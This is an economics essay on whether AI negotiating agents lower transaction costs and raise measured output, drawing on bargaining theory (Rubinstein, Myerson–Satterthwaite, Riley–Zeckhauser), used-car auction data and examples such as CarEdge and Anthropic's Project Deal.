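# AI agents that bargain for buyers and sellers: effects on transaction costs and measured economic output

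## The argument that cheaper bargaining raises output

A bargaining AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that looks for trading partners, negotiates terms and closes deals on the instructions of a person or firm, called its principal. Companies already sell such agents to car buyers, and economists have begun to study what happens to markets when bargaining costs very little. If deals become cheaper to make, a country might produce more with the workers and machines it has, and the gain might appear in its gross domestic product (GDP) and productivity figures, but both claims need an argument.

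### What a used car costs beyond its price

In late summer 2025 Cox Automotive (2026), a company that serves American car dealers, surveyed 770 people who had acquired a used vehicle in the previous year. The purchase took them 14 hours and 38 minutes on average. They spent 7 hours and 45 minutes of that researching and shopping online, 49 minutes discussing it with others, and just under three hours each on visiting other sellers and on dealing with the one they bought from. The time with sellers covers haggling as well as test drives and paperwork.

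Transaction costs also include payments to go-betweens, which most people make because they would rather not find a stranger with the right car and inspect it themselves. CarMax, a large American used-car retailer, reported in *Introduces Strategy for Growth* (2026) a gross profit of $2,177 on each used car it sold to the public in the quarter to 31 May 2026. That margin has to cover showrooms and sales staff as well as profit. Delay is another transaction cost, because a buyer who shops for three weeks goes without the car for that time, and the seller's money stays tied up in it.

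Some deals also fail even though both sides would have gained from them. Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied the wholesale auctions where car dealers buy their stock. Larsen estimated that 17–24% of negotiating pairs failed to trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, and that these failures eliminated 12–23% of the potential gains from trade. These buyers bargain as part of their job, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the failures.

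Suppose a buyer would pay at most $16,000 for a car and its owner would accept no less than $14,000. These limits are their *reservation prices*, which each side usually keeps to itself. The $2,000 difference is the *surplus*, or gains from trade, which is lost if they fail to make a deal. If they do, the price determines how they divide it. At $15,200, the buyer gains $800 and the seller $1,200. If a tougher negotiator gets the buyer a price of $14,700, the buyer gains $1,300 and the seller $700, but the total is still $2,000. The buyer's extra $500 is a *transfer* from the seller.

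A *transaction cost* is the cost of using a market, which includes finding a partner, agreeing terms, writing the contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. A buyer who values an hour at $25 puts about $366 of time into a purchase that takes 14 hours and 38 minutes. No seller receives that $366. A broker does receive a fee, but it pays for work that the broker could have put into something else. If the surplus on the car fell to $300, a buyer who expected to spend $366 of time would do better not to buy, and the two sides would miss a trade that would have benefited both had it been free to arrange. If the buyer's time cost fell to $50, the trade would go ahead, provided the buyer's share of the $300 was more than $50.

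The idea goes back to the British economist Ronald Coase, who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if prices coordinate production as well as economists said they did. He answered that "there is a cost of using the price mechanism". Someone has to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Inside a firm, one contract replaces many because the employee agrees to follow directions, within limits, for a given wage. Coase wrote of "marketing costs"; the phrase "transaction costs" came later, as Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) notes. He expected specialists who sell price information to reduce these costs but not eliminate them. His reasoning implies that if markets become cheaper to use, firms should buy in more of what they now do for themselves.

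### What a negotiating agent does

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market that Anthropic ran for staff in its San Francisco office in December 2025, with an AI agent on each side of every deal. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each of 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers were used as the agents' written instructions. The agents then took turns in a chat channel, where each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. One seller's agent listed an ageing folding bicycle at around $75. A buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55, the seller's agent suggested $65, and they agreed on that price. The agents did not ask the employees to approve any deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side, but only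 one was used for actual exchanges. The agents in that version closed 186 deals, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

CarEdge, an American company, sells an agent that haggles with human car dealers for $40 a month. The buyer specifies a car, and the agent contacts dealers using an email address and phone number it creates under an alias, so the buyer stays anonymous. Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*, reports that the agent got one dealer to lower its quote on a Toyota RAV4 from $37,356 to $35,600. CarEdge's chief executive told Smith that the agent saves users more than $1,000 and about five hours of messages on average. The time saved is a reduction in transaction costs, but the $1,756 discount on the RAV4 is a transfer from dealer to buyer, unless the buyer would not have bought the car at the first quote, in which case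 the haggling produced a sale that would not otherwise have happened.

Automated haggling is at least thirty years old. On 30 October 1996 the MIT Media Laboratory gave 171 visitors goods and play money and had them trade through agents on a system called Kasbah. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports that each user set a desired price and a limit, then chose one of three strategies for how fast the agent would move between them. Of the 625 agents, 510 made deals. Since 2010 researchers have also held the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), in which negotiating programs bargain with each other. Kasbah's agents could handle nine kinds of goods and two kinds of message, whereas an agent built on a language model can haggle in ordinary prose over almost anything.

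### Output and productivity

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Final products go to households, government, investment or export. Producers use up intermediate products in making other things, and statisticians subtract these to avoid counting them twice, because the $4 price of a loaf already includes $1 of flour. Nominal GDP values production at current prices, and real GDP removes the effect of price changes. A used car entered GDP in the year the factory built it, so its resale adds only the dealer's service. GDP is based on the prices people pay, not on their reservation prices. If a buyer pays $15,200 for a car worth $16,000 to them, GDP does not include their $800 gain.

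*Total factor productivity* is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it. Economists usually measure its growth by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the stock of capital by 4%, and labour earns two thirds of national income and capital one third. With those shares as weights, inputs grow by 2% (two thirds of 1% plus one third of 4%), so total factor productivity grows by 1%. Better technology can raise total factor productivity, and so can moving goods, workers and machines to places where they are more useful, which mostly happens through trade.

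### Four premises

The argument that bargaining agents raise measured output then runs as follows:

1. AI agents make it cheaper to find trading partners and agree terms.
2. Cheaper bargaining produces more trades, or better-matched ones. It does not merely move money from one side to the other or invite more bargaining.
3. Those trades raise what an economy produces from given labour and capital.
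4. Official statistics record the rise.

If all four hold, measured output and productivity rise. Any one of them can fail even if those before it hold. The size of the effect at each step also matters, because a large fall in costs can raise output only a little if it brings few new trades.

Premise 1 is about the total cost of a deal, including what the agent adds. Slides for a talk by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) divide delegation into telling the AI what to do, letting it try, and judging whether the work is acceptable. If it is not, the user starts again. The time the principal spends instructing and checking the agent must be subtracted from the saving, along with any time the other side loses.

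An episode at a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City illustrates that last item, and also the worry about "more bargaining" in premise 2. *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (CDG News, 2026) reports that the general manager, Chris Hudson, set CarEdge's agent on his own sales team without telling them, and they spent four hours negotiating with it. Hudson then built an agent for the dealership, which made what he believes is the first car sale between two AI agents. Haggling that takes a buyer almost no effort can still take hours of a seller's time, and a seller can respond with its own agent. Premise 2 concerns whether the two sides then make more trades or haggle longer over the same ones.

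Premise 3 requires better-matched trades to increase production, not just customer satisfaction. A driver who finds the same car in a preferred colour has made a better-matched trade, but nobody produces more because of it. A workshop that finds a cheaper supplier for the same part, or a welder who finds the firm that most needs welding, does change what the economy can produce. Premise 4 concerns what GDP measures. A car buyer who gets back five evening hours is better off, but GDP does not include the value of free time.

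### The case that agents will transform markets

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that AI agents could dramatically cut transaction costs and so change how markets work. Transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, because people have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance. An agent could do these tasks at very low marginal cost. In their slides, Horton and colleagues give a longer list of tasks for consumers, from working out what one wants to handling disputes and returns. They also note that some people enjoy running errands, citing an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes. For these people, an agent that saved the time would take away part of what they are buying.

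Whether lower costs lead to more trades depends on how people would use cheap agents. Shahidi and colleagues say people can hand over decisions they would otherwise make badly for lack of information or attention, or accept decisions of similar or even lower quality because they take so much less effort. Some tasks would also become worth attempting for the first time. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, gives the examples of sourcing contractors, comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first where people already hire human ones, as in real estate and job search, because the stakes there are high and one side often has far more practice than the other.

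Agents would also bargain differently from people. Standard models assume that negotiators are impatient because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start earlier, hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for longer. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that begins haggling over summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. They also see a use for market designs that people find too laborious, such as deferred acceptance. In this matching procedure, one side makes proposals in order of preference and the other holds on to the best it has received so far. It works well in theory but requires everyone to rank a long list of options. Few people have the patience to do this, but an agent could do it for them.

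They come closest to premise 3 in a claim about what firms would make. If agents steadily direct demand towards better products, producers see more clearly what buyers value, and investing in quality is more profitable than investing in persuasion. They judge outcomes throughout by welfare and market efficiency and don't estimate effects on GDP or productivity, so the last two premises need support from elsewhere.

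Shahidi and colleagues also describe what could go wrong. When applying for a job takes no effort, an employer can receive so many applications that it becomes harder to pick the right candidate. Firms may make their prices more confusing to defeat agents that compare them. The internet largely did not eliminate price differences between sellers, though economists once expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues therefore write that "the net welfare effects remain an empirical question". After the Kasbah experiment, Chavez and colleagues similarly believed that agents could "dramatically reduce transaction costs" but called the effects of wide deployment an open issue. Shahidi and colleagues write that agents could either create prosperity or bring about "merely rent-redistributive outcomes", in which buyers and sellers pay for ever better negotiators to divide the same surplus.

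## The time and effort a negotiation takes

Faster negotiation can mean that people spend fewer hours haggling or that they reach a deal sooner. On Best Offer, eBay's haggling feature, each side has 48 hours to answer an offer and can make up to three, as Backus and Tadelis explain in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020). A negotiation there can last more than a week but take only a few minutes of typing. By contrast, the four hours that the Salt Lake City sales team spent dealing with CarEdge's agent were a labour cost regardless of when the deal was made.

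For an ordinary purchase, labour usually costs more than delay. In the example of the used car with the $2,000 surplus, if a deal in a year's time is worth about 10% less to both sides than the same deal today, a week's delay costs the two of them just under $4. Half an hour of haggling on each side, at $25 an hour, costs $25. Delay matters more to a buyer who has no other way to get to work, and much more in a strike, where workers lose pay and the firm loses sales every day.

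### Rubinstein's game

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) presents the standard model of delay. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division. Player 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later. They can keep alternating offers forever, and neither gets anything until they agree. Each player has a *discount factor*, d1 for Player 1 and d2 for Player 2, which is the share of its value that a deal keeps when it comes one round later. Each player knows the other's discount factor.

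Players can't bind themselves to a demand. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that if player 1 could commit to taking no less than 80%, player 2 could do no better than accept 20%, and the same reasoning would support any other division. Rubinstein therefore ruled out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came, which leaves only one possible division.

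Let x be the share player 1 keeps when player 1 proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when player 2 proposes.

1. If player 2 refuses, player 2 proposes next and keeps y, which is worth d2·y now. Player 1 must offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − x = d2·y.
2. By the same reasoning, when player 2 proposes, 1 − y = d1·x.
3. Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

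Player 2 accepts this first offer because waiting would bring nothing better. This is the only equilibrium outcome because player 1's best and worst possible equilibrium shares must both satisfy the same two equations, which have only one solution.

The time between offers affects the result through the discount factors. Suppose player 1 discounts at a rate r1 of 5% a year and player 2 at a rate r2 of 10%, with continuous compounding, and they are dividing the $2,000 on the car. If a year passes between offers, player 1 gets $1,366 when player 1 makes the first offer and $1,300 when player 2 does. If a month passes, player 1 gets $1,336 and $1,331 respectively. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, player 1's share tends to r2/(r1 + r2), which here is two-thirds, or $1,333, whoever makes the first offer.

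The two shares always add up to $2,000. The players agree on the first offer even when offers are a year apart, so faster offers don't bring agreement any sooner. They remove the advantage of going first but don't increase the total. A player who becomes more patient gets a larger share, and the other player gets less. If player 2's discount rate fell to 5%, player 2 would get half of the $2,000 instead of a third. If both rates halved, the division would stay the same. An agent doesn't automatically make its principal more patient, because the discount rate reflects what the principal loses by waiting for the car.

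Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs a player a fixed amount, such as the cost of labour. The split is far more lopsided in this version. Player 1, who makes the first offer, gets the whole pie if their cost per round is lower, but only an amount equal to player 2's cost if it is higher. Suppose a buyer's agent haggles for 2 cents a round against a salesperson whose time costs $2 a round. The buyer would take everything if the agent made the first offer, and all but 2 cents if the salesperson did. If the costs are equal and small, many outcomes are possible, including some in which the players refuse offers and agree late. Two sides that rent the same AI model at the same price would be close to this case.

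Real bargainers rarely take everything. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that fairness and learning both affected the outcome, and that people tended to refuse unequal offers. In the eBay data, buyers who choose slower shipping, a rough sign of patience, pay less, as the model predicts. But only about 17% of negotiations end with the seller accepting the buyer's first offer, while the model predicts immediate agreement.

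### Where delay comes from

If fully informed players agree at once, long negotiations need another explanation, most commonly private information. A seller who secretly needs the sale has a lot to lose by waiting, so, as Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* explains, a long wait is believable evidence that the seller doesn't need it. Reputation can also cause delay. Cramton (1991), in *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, suggests that a seller may refuse to improve an offer for fear that the buyer will then expect further concessions. Deadlines cause delay when neither side loses anything by waiting for them. A buyer may also need approval from a bank or a board, which the agents can't speed up by exchanging messages faster.

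Delay can occur even when both sides have full information. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) studied players who also choose how to act while they disagree, as a union does when it decides whether to strike. These players may agree late if they are patient enough. Shorter rounds bring both players' discount factors closer to 1, so faster offers would make these delays easier to sustain.

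Cramton's 1991 model includes the costs of both labour and delay, so it can show what happens when only labour gets cheaper. Both sides know that the seller's reservation price is zero, but only the buyer knows the buyer's, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides pay the same amount for each hour of talks. When this cost is very high compared with the cost of delay, the third of buyers with the highest reservation prices accept the seller's first offer. The middle third wait before making a counter-offer, and the length of the wait shows how little they would pay. The lowest third walk away immediately. Of the potential gains from trade, 22.2% are lost, half because buyers walk away and half because of the cost of talking.

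With no labour cost, nobody walks away, but 18.7% of the gains are still lost to delay, so removing the cost recovers only 3.5 percentage points. The labour cost made a buyer's wait more expensive and therefore more convincing, so without it buyers have to wait longer to be as convincing. The figures depend on an even spread of buyers and on a rule that stops the seller from improving an offer while waiting for a reply. Cramton concedes that this rule is open to criticism. I put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size.

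### Haggling and posted prices

Many buyers never start to haggle. *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (Jindal and Newberry, 2018) estimates from refrigerator sales that starting a negotiation costs a buyer $28 on average in effort and discomfort, so a buyer who expects to save less than that pays the marked price. For mobile phones on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, *Meet Me Halfway* (Zhang, Manchanda and Chu, 2016) puts the average cost at 9 yuan, or about $1.50, and finds it higher in richer provinces. Part of the cost is embarrassment, and the published version of *Meet Me Halfway* counts this loss of face separately from the cost of starting to bargain. On eBay, buyers are more likely to pay the asking price for items listed below $50, and sellers are more likely to accept a low offer on them than to haggle. An agent could remove the typing and probably most of the embarrassment.

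Bargaining agents can produce more trade when a buyer would pay less than the posted price but more than the seller's minimum. Suppose a shop posts a lamp at $50, the seller would accept $35, and a buyer would pay at most $45. At the posted price there is no sale, and they lose $10 of potential surplus. Haggling would take $10 worth of each person's time, which is $20 in total for a $10 surplus, so neither starts. If agents can settle the price for a few cents, they might agree on $40, and each side would gain almost $5.

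Now suppose the buyer would pay up to $60. Without haggling, the lamp sells for $50 and the surplus is $25. An agent that gets the price down to $42 moves $8 from the seller to the buyer without changing the surplus. If the two would otherwise have haggled in person, the agents also save them time worth $20, but the number of lamps sold is the same.

The seller usually can't tell these buyers apart, and the $60 buyer's agent has good reason to bargain as if its limit were $45. Suppose half of the buyers are of each kind. At a firm $50, the seller makes $15 from one buyer in two, an average of $7.50 per buyer. If the seller haggles with everyone and settles at $40, the average is $5. Haggling sells twice as many lamps and raises the total surplus, but the seller earns less and would rather not haggle, even if haggling took no time or effort.

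Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Selling Strategies*. A seller who meets buyers one at a time, and can commit to a policy, earns the most by naming one price and refusing to change it. Suppose buyers' limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the item costs the seller nothing. A firm price of $50 sells to half of the buyers and earns $25 per buyer on average. Suppose the seller instead asks for $60 and, after a refusal, has a 50% chance of offering $40 and otherwise ends the talks. A buyer with a limit of $70 gains $10 by accepting $60, but $15 on average by refusing it. Only buyers with limits above $80 accept $60. Those with limits between $40 and $80 refuse it in the hope of being offered $40, and the seller's average revenue falls to $20 per buyer.

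The proof covers every haggling scheme, because under any of them a buyer with a higher limit must be at least as likely to get the item. In this example, selling to a buyer with a limit of v dollars adds 2v − 100 dollars to revenue, after subtracting what the seller gives up to keep buyers with higher limits from holding out. Since that amount is negative for limits below $50 and positive for limits above it, the seller earns the most by selling to every buyer whose limit is above $50 and to none whose limit is below it. A firm price of $50 achieves this.

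In Riley and Zeckhauser's model, a seller does better with a firm price than by haggling, even though haggling takes buyers no time or effort. If haggling took every buyer the same amount of time, it would be even less profitable for the seller. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents will bring haggling back to shops by making it easier.

There are exceptions. *Possibly Final Offers* shows that a seller can gain from an offer that may or may not be final if the buyers with high limits dislike risk. Biswas and McHardy find that competition and the seller's own attitude to risk matter too. Scott and Sattler, in *The Theory of List Price*, model a firm that sells at list price to those willing to pay it and negotiates with some of the others, unless negotiating costs too much. Making negotiation easier could then add sales like the one to the $45 lamp buyer. But this works only while buyers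 with high limits pay the list price without asking for a discount, and agents would spare them the effort of asking too. Riley and Zeckhauser also mention that fixed prices save a department store from having to teach every salesperson which discounts to allow, and from the risk that staff collude with customers. Selling agents could make these advantages less important.

On Taobao, haggling seems to have affected effort much more than trade. Zhang and colleagues used data on 39,625 phone sales, 16% of which involved a successful haggle, to simulate a ban on bargaining. In the simulation, posted prices fell by 1.1%, the average price paid hardly changed, and the share of visitors who bought rose by about 1%. Buyers saved effort worth 6% of daily sales. Agents might save buyers much of that effort without a ban. The simulation is less informative about how much trade would change if haggling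 took no effort, because many more buyers would then ask for discounts.

More haggling can also raise prices for buyers who don't haggle. In Gill and Thanassoulis's model (*Too Many Bargainers Spoil The Broth*, 2007), a high list price helps firms charge hagglers more, because hagglers pay the list price if they get no discount. With four firms, no production costs, and buyers whose maximum prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100, their formula gives a list price of $20 if nobody haggles. If half of the buyers haggle, the list price rises to about $27 when 80% of hagglers ask only one firm for a discount, and to about $22 when 20% do. Consumers as a group gain only if hagglers are likely enough to ask several firms, which agents could easily do.

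### Starting earlier, talking longer and asking more sellers

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do all three. Starting early creates surplus if an early deal changes what people do. A landlord who has a tenant for summer 2027 can plan repairs around the stay, and the tenant can stop looking. Otherwise, starting early may only make the talks longer. The rental begins on the same day whether the two sign in February 2026 or February 2027, so they lose little by waiting, and in Rubinstein's game players settle because they lose by waiting. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, consider another reason to settle, the risk that talks break down, which could happen here if the landlord found another tenant. Until that risk becomes serious, two agents could keep talking for months.

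Longer negotiations create surplus when the effort would otherwise have made people give up, as with the $45 lamp buyer or the lowest third of buyers in Cramton's model. Shahidi and colleagues expect negotiation over purchases that are now too small to justify it, which fits the eBay pattern below $50. But a refusal that costs an agent a fraction of a cent is poor evidence that its principal can do without the deal. The principal still loses by waiting, so a principal who wants to show that they can do without the deal has to wait longer.

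Low negotiating costs also make it harder to threaten credibly to leave. Cramton notes that a seller may prefer an expensive negotiator because the expense makes it believable that the seller will give up after a refusal. An agent that costs a few cents a day gives its principal no such reason to stop. The principal could tell the agent to make one offer and then leave, but this helps only if the other side believes the instruction is real.

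Asking many sellers creates surplus if it finds a better match. If they all offer the same car, asking more of them can affect only the price, and may not change even that. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that an alternative offer matters only if it beats what the bargainer would have got anyway. In the used-car example, an equally patient buyer and seller settle at about $15,000. A standing offer of $14,800 from another buyer doesn't change the price, because the seller can already get more than that. If the standing offer is $15,500, the price rises to $15,500, which moves about $500 from the buyer to the seller.

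Every extra conversation also takes someone's time if people still handle replies for the other side. If an agent asks 20 dealers for quotes and each dealer's staff spend 15 minutes replying, at $25 an hour, the replies cost the dealers $125 in total. That is about a third of the $366 worth of time that a used-car buyer spends on the whole purchase, and 19 of the dealers make no sale.

If the dealers use agents too, computing replaces that labour. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's price could rise with the stakes if it performs better with more computing power, although they expect the benefit of extra computing to diminish. Nobody would buy much computing to bargain over a $50 lamp, but on a house, where a tougher negotiator might move the price by $10,000, each side could spend hundreds of dollars on computing mainly to cancel out the other's. The house would then sell for about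 the same price as before.

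## Private information and why cheap bargaining can still fail

Even if agents made haggling free and instant, the owner of the used car would not reveal that $14,000 is enough, and the buyer would not admit to having $16,000 to spend, because either admission would lead to a worse price. In Cramton's model, only the buyer has such a secret, and 18.7% of the potential gains are lost even when haggling is free. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that when both sides have one, under fairly general conditions, no method of bargaining can bring about every trade worth making.

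### Why both sides bluff

Suppose the two sides each state a limit and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. The owner would accept $14,000 and knows only that the buyer's limit is between $13,000 and $17,000, with every figure equally likely. Assume for now that the buyer states their true limit. If the owner claims to need $14,100, 72.5% of possible buyers would still buy, and each would pay $50 more. The owner loses the 2.5% of buyers whose limits are between $14,000 and $14,100, but would have made at most $50 from any of them. On average, the bluff gains the owner about $36 from higher prices and loses less than $1 from missed sales.

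A bigger bluff puts more valuable deals at risk, so the owner overstates their minimum price only up to a point. The buyer has the same reason to understate the most they would pay. When both bluff, they fail to agree whenever the true surplus is smaller than the two bluffs combined. More skill doesn't solve this, because a skilful negotiator who can't see the other side's limit would bluff too.

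### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns a single negotiation and makes these assumptions:

- One seller has one indivisible object, and one buyer might want it.
- Each side knows its own reservation price but not the other's. It knows only the range of values the other side could have and how likely each one is, and its own value is no clue to the other's.
- Every value in each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so the two sides can't be sure in advance that a trade is worth making.
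- Both sides are risk neutral, and what the object is worth to them doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Each side misstates its value if that pays.
- Each side can refuse to take part, and does so if it expects to lose.
- Nobody else puts money into the deal.

If all of these conditions hold, then under any bargaining procedure some pairs will fail to trade even though the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

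Myerson and Satterthwaite used the *revelation principle* to cover every possible bargaining procedure. Once each side has found its best strategy in a procedure, however many offers it allows, a mediator could replace the bargaining. The mediator would ask each side for its value in confidence, work out what people with those values would have done, and announce the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because a lie would amount to choosing a worse strategy in the original bargaining. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both sides report honestly to a mediator, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to prove their result for those equivalents.

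The argument is short when each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

1. A buyer with a value of 0.61 can always behave like a buyer with a value of 0.60. The imitator gets the object just as often and on the same terms, but values it 0.01 more. The 0.61 buyer must therefore expect to gain more than the 0.60 buyer, by at least 0.01 times the chance of getting the object.
2. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, which is the chance that the seller's value is lower. Adding up the steps from 0 to v gives this buyer an expected gain of at least v²/2. The average over all buyers is 1/6.
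3. By the same reasoning, sellers must expect to gain at least 1/6 on average, so the two sides together need 1/3.
4. The trades create only 1/6 on average, because half of the pairs should trade and their average surplus is 1/3.

An outsider would have to pay in the missing 1/6, which is as much as the trades themselves create.

This argument depends on having a slightly different buyer to imitate. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 allows every trade that would benefit both sides. This no longer works if in-between values have even a small chance of occurring.

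Other exceptions come from relaxing the remaining assumptions. The textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites Preston McAfee's proof that the result can fail for goods traded in continuous quantities. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk averse or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. This exception probably helps least where agents would trade most, because a firm whose agents make thousands of small deals has little reason to worry about losing any one of them.

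### The best that free bargaining can do

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple bargaining game in work published in 1983. Buyer and seller name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the game has an equilibrium with these strategies:

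- A seller with value s asks for (2/3)s + 1/4.
- A buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12.

A seller with a value of 0.5 asks for 0.583. A buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a surplus of 0.2. The buyer's low offer is sensible. Against sellers who use this strategy, an honest offer of 0.7 would succeed 67.5% of the time and earn the buyer 0.076 on average. The offer of 0.55 succeeds only 45% of the time but earns 0.101 on average, because the buyer pays less when it succeeds.

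The buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. Trades therefore happen 9/32 of the time (28%), although a trade would be worthwhile half the time. The total surplus is 9/64, or 84% of the *first-best surplus* of 1/6, which the pair would get if every worthwhile trade took place. The pair misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the surplus, because the missed trades are the least valuable. If 1 stands for $1,000, the average missed trade would have created $119 of surplus, compared with $500 for the average completed trade.

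Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better with these values, so even two perfect AI negotiators with unlimited time would get at most 84% if each bargained only for its own principal. They could also get less, because the same game has an equilibrium in which the seller always asks for 1, the buyer always offers 0, and they never trade. Neither side can gain by changing its price alone.

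### Used-car dealers and eBay sellers

The loss from private information in a real market depends on how buyers' and sellers' valuations are distributed, so a theorem alone can't show how large it is. Larsen was the first to estimate it. His data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six American auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010. About half of the cars belonged to dealers, and the rest to banks, rental companies and other large institutions. The seller set a secret minimum price and dealers bid. If the top bid fell short, the auction house telephoned the seller, who could accept the bid, make a counter-offer or end the talks. After a counter-offer, calls alternated between the buyer and seller, typically two to three hours apart, until one side accepted or gave up.

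The auction houses recorded every offer made by phone but not what anyone would really have paid or accepted. Larsen worked out the spread of buyers' values from the auction prices, on the assumption that a dealer keeps bidding until the price reaches the dealer's limit. For sellers he used the response to the first offer. A seller who accepts $6,000 must value the car at $6,000 or less, and one who walks away from $6,000 must value it at $6,000 or more. A counter-offer doesn't settle the matter, so his results are ranges. For cars sold by dealers, he compared the actual bargaining with four alternatives:

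| How the two sides trade | Average gains per negotiation | Negotiations that end in a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade happens | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Best possible procedure with private information | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| Seller makes one final offer | $2,344–4,999 | 63–80% |
| Buyer makes one final offer | $1,776–4,332 | 27–61% |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

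The dealers lost $422–1,139 per negotiation compared with the first row, or 17–23% of the potential gains. The loss was 12–20% for the institutions' cars. About 35% of negotiations failed, and in over half of those, both the buyer and the seller could have gained from a deal. Larsen (2019), in *The losses from failed negotiations*, puts the auction house's fees at about $300 a car, so failed bargaining probably cost these traders more than the fees did.

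Under the theorem, only $9–59 of the dealers' loss was unavoidable. That is less than 3% of the potential gains, compared with 16% in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example. Among these dealers, 82–87% of pairs should trade, compared with half in that example, because most sellers valued their cars well below what the top bidder would pay. The best possible procedure would still miss some worthwhile trades, but only those with little surplus.

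That leaves $377–1,123 per negotiation that better bargaining could in principle recover. Larsen suggests several reasons for the gap. The dealers may have settled into a bad equilibrium, a milder version of the one in which nobody trades. Taking turns to make offers may be inefficient however well people do it. And the theoretically best procedure may be impractical, because everyone would have to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed and understand why honesty is in their interest. Agents could help most with this last problem, since they could estimate the distribution from past sales and follow rules that a busy dealer wouldn't take the time to learn.

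The $9–59 loss, which would remain even under the best possible rules, is only part of what secrecy costs these dealers. Larsen points out that the other problems also stem from private information, and that many of them might disappear if each side knew the other's limit.

The third row of the table suggests that this market loses gains from trade because sellers don't commit to their offers, rather than because buyers and sellers communicate too little. If sellers made one final offer and kept to it, total gains would be close to the maximum. Sellers in Riley and Zeckhauser's model would also choose to do this. But buyers' average gains would fall from $822–845 to $474–649, so an auction house that needs to attract buyers might not want to require it.

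The auction probably makes the bargaining easier, since it selects the buyer willing to pay the most. When Larsen simulated bargaining between the seller and a randomly chosen bidder, the loss rose to 39–45% of the potential gains. Private sales, where a seller deals with whoever replies to an advertisement, may be closer to this case.

In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) examined haggling over more than 25 million eBay listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, more than the 17% that Backus and Tadelis report, but most still ended late or without a deal, which fits theories of bargaining with private information. These results don't show how much surplus was lost, because some buyers who failed to reach a deal may have valued the item less than the seller did.

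### Showing a secret without giving it away

An agent might reduce the loss by proving its principal's limit to the other side. The limit is usually in the agent's written instructions, which the other side could ask to see. Showing them would relax the assumption that each side's value is private. A buyer with a low limit would be glad to show it. Sellers would then suspect that buyers who refused had high limits, which would put pressure on those buyers to show theirs.

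But instructions contain only what the principal chose to write. A buyer who would pay $16,000 can write "at most $14,800" and let an honest agent disclose it. The buyer has then bluffed before the bargaining starts, so the theorem still applies.

Hard evidence, such as a dealer's invoice, a rival's written offer or the ceiling on a car loan, is more useful because it narrows the range of values that a person could have. If the evidence showed that the buyer would pay at least $15,000 and the owner would accept $15,000, the ranges would no longer overlap, and both would accept that price whatever their exact values. An agent could collect and check such documents cheaply. A seller's agent could also estimate the buyer's limit from past purchases, but the buyer might then pay more for a car they would have bought anyway.

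Sellers often have private information about the product as well as about their own limits. If the product is information, showing it can destroy the sale, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that if sellers hide the content, buyers will pay only the average price, and sellers of the most valuable information will leave the market.

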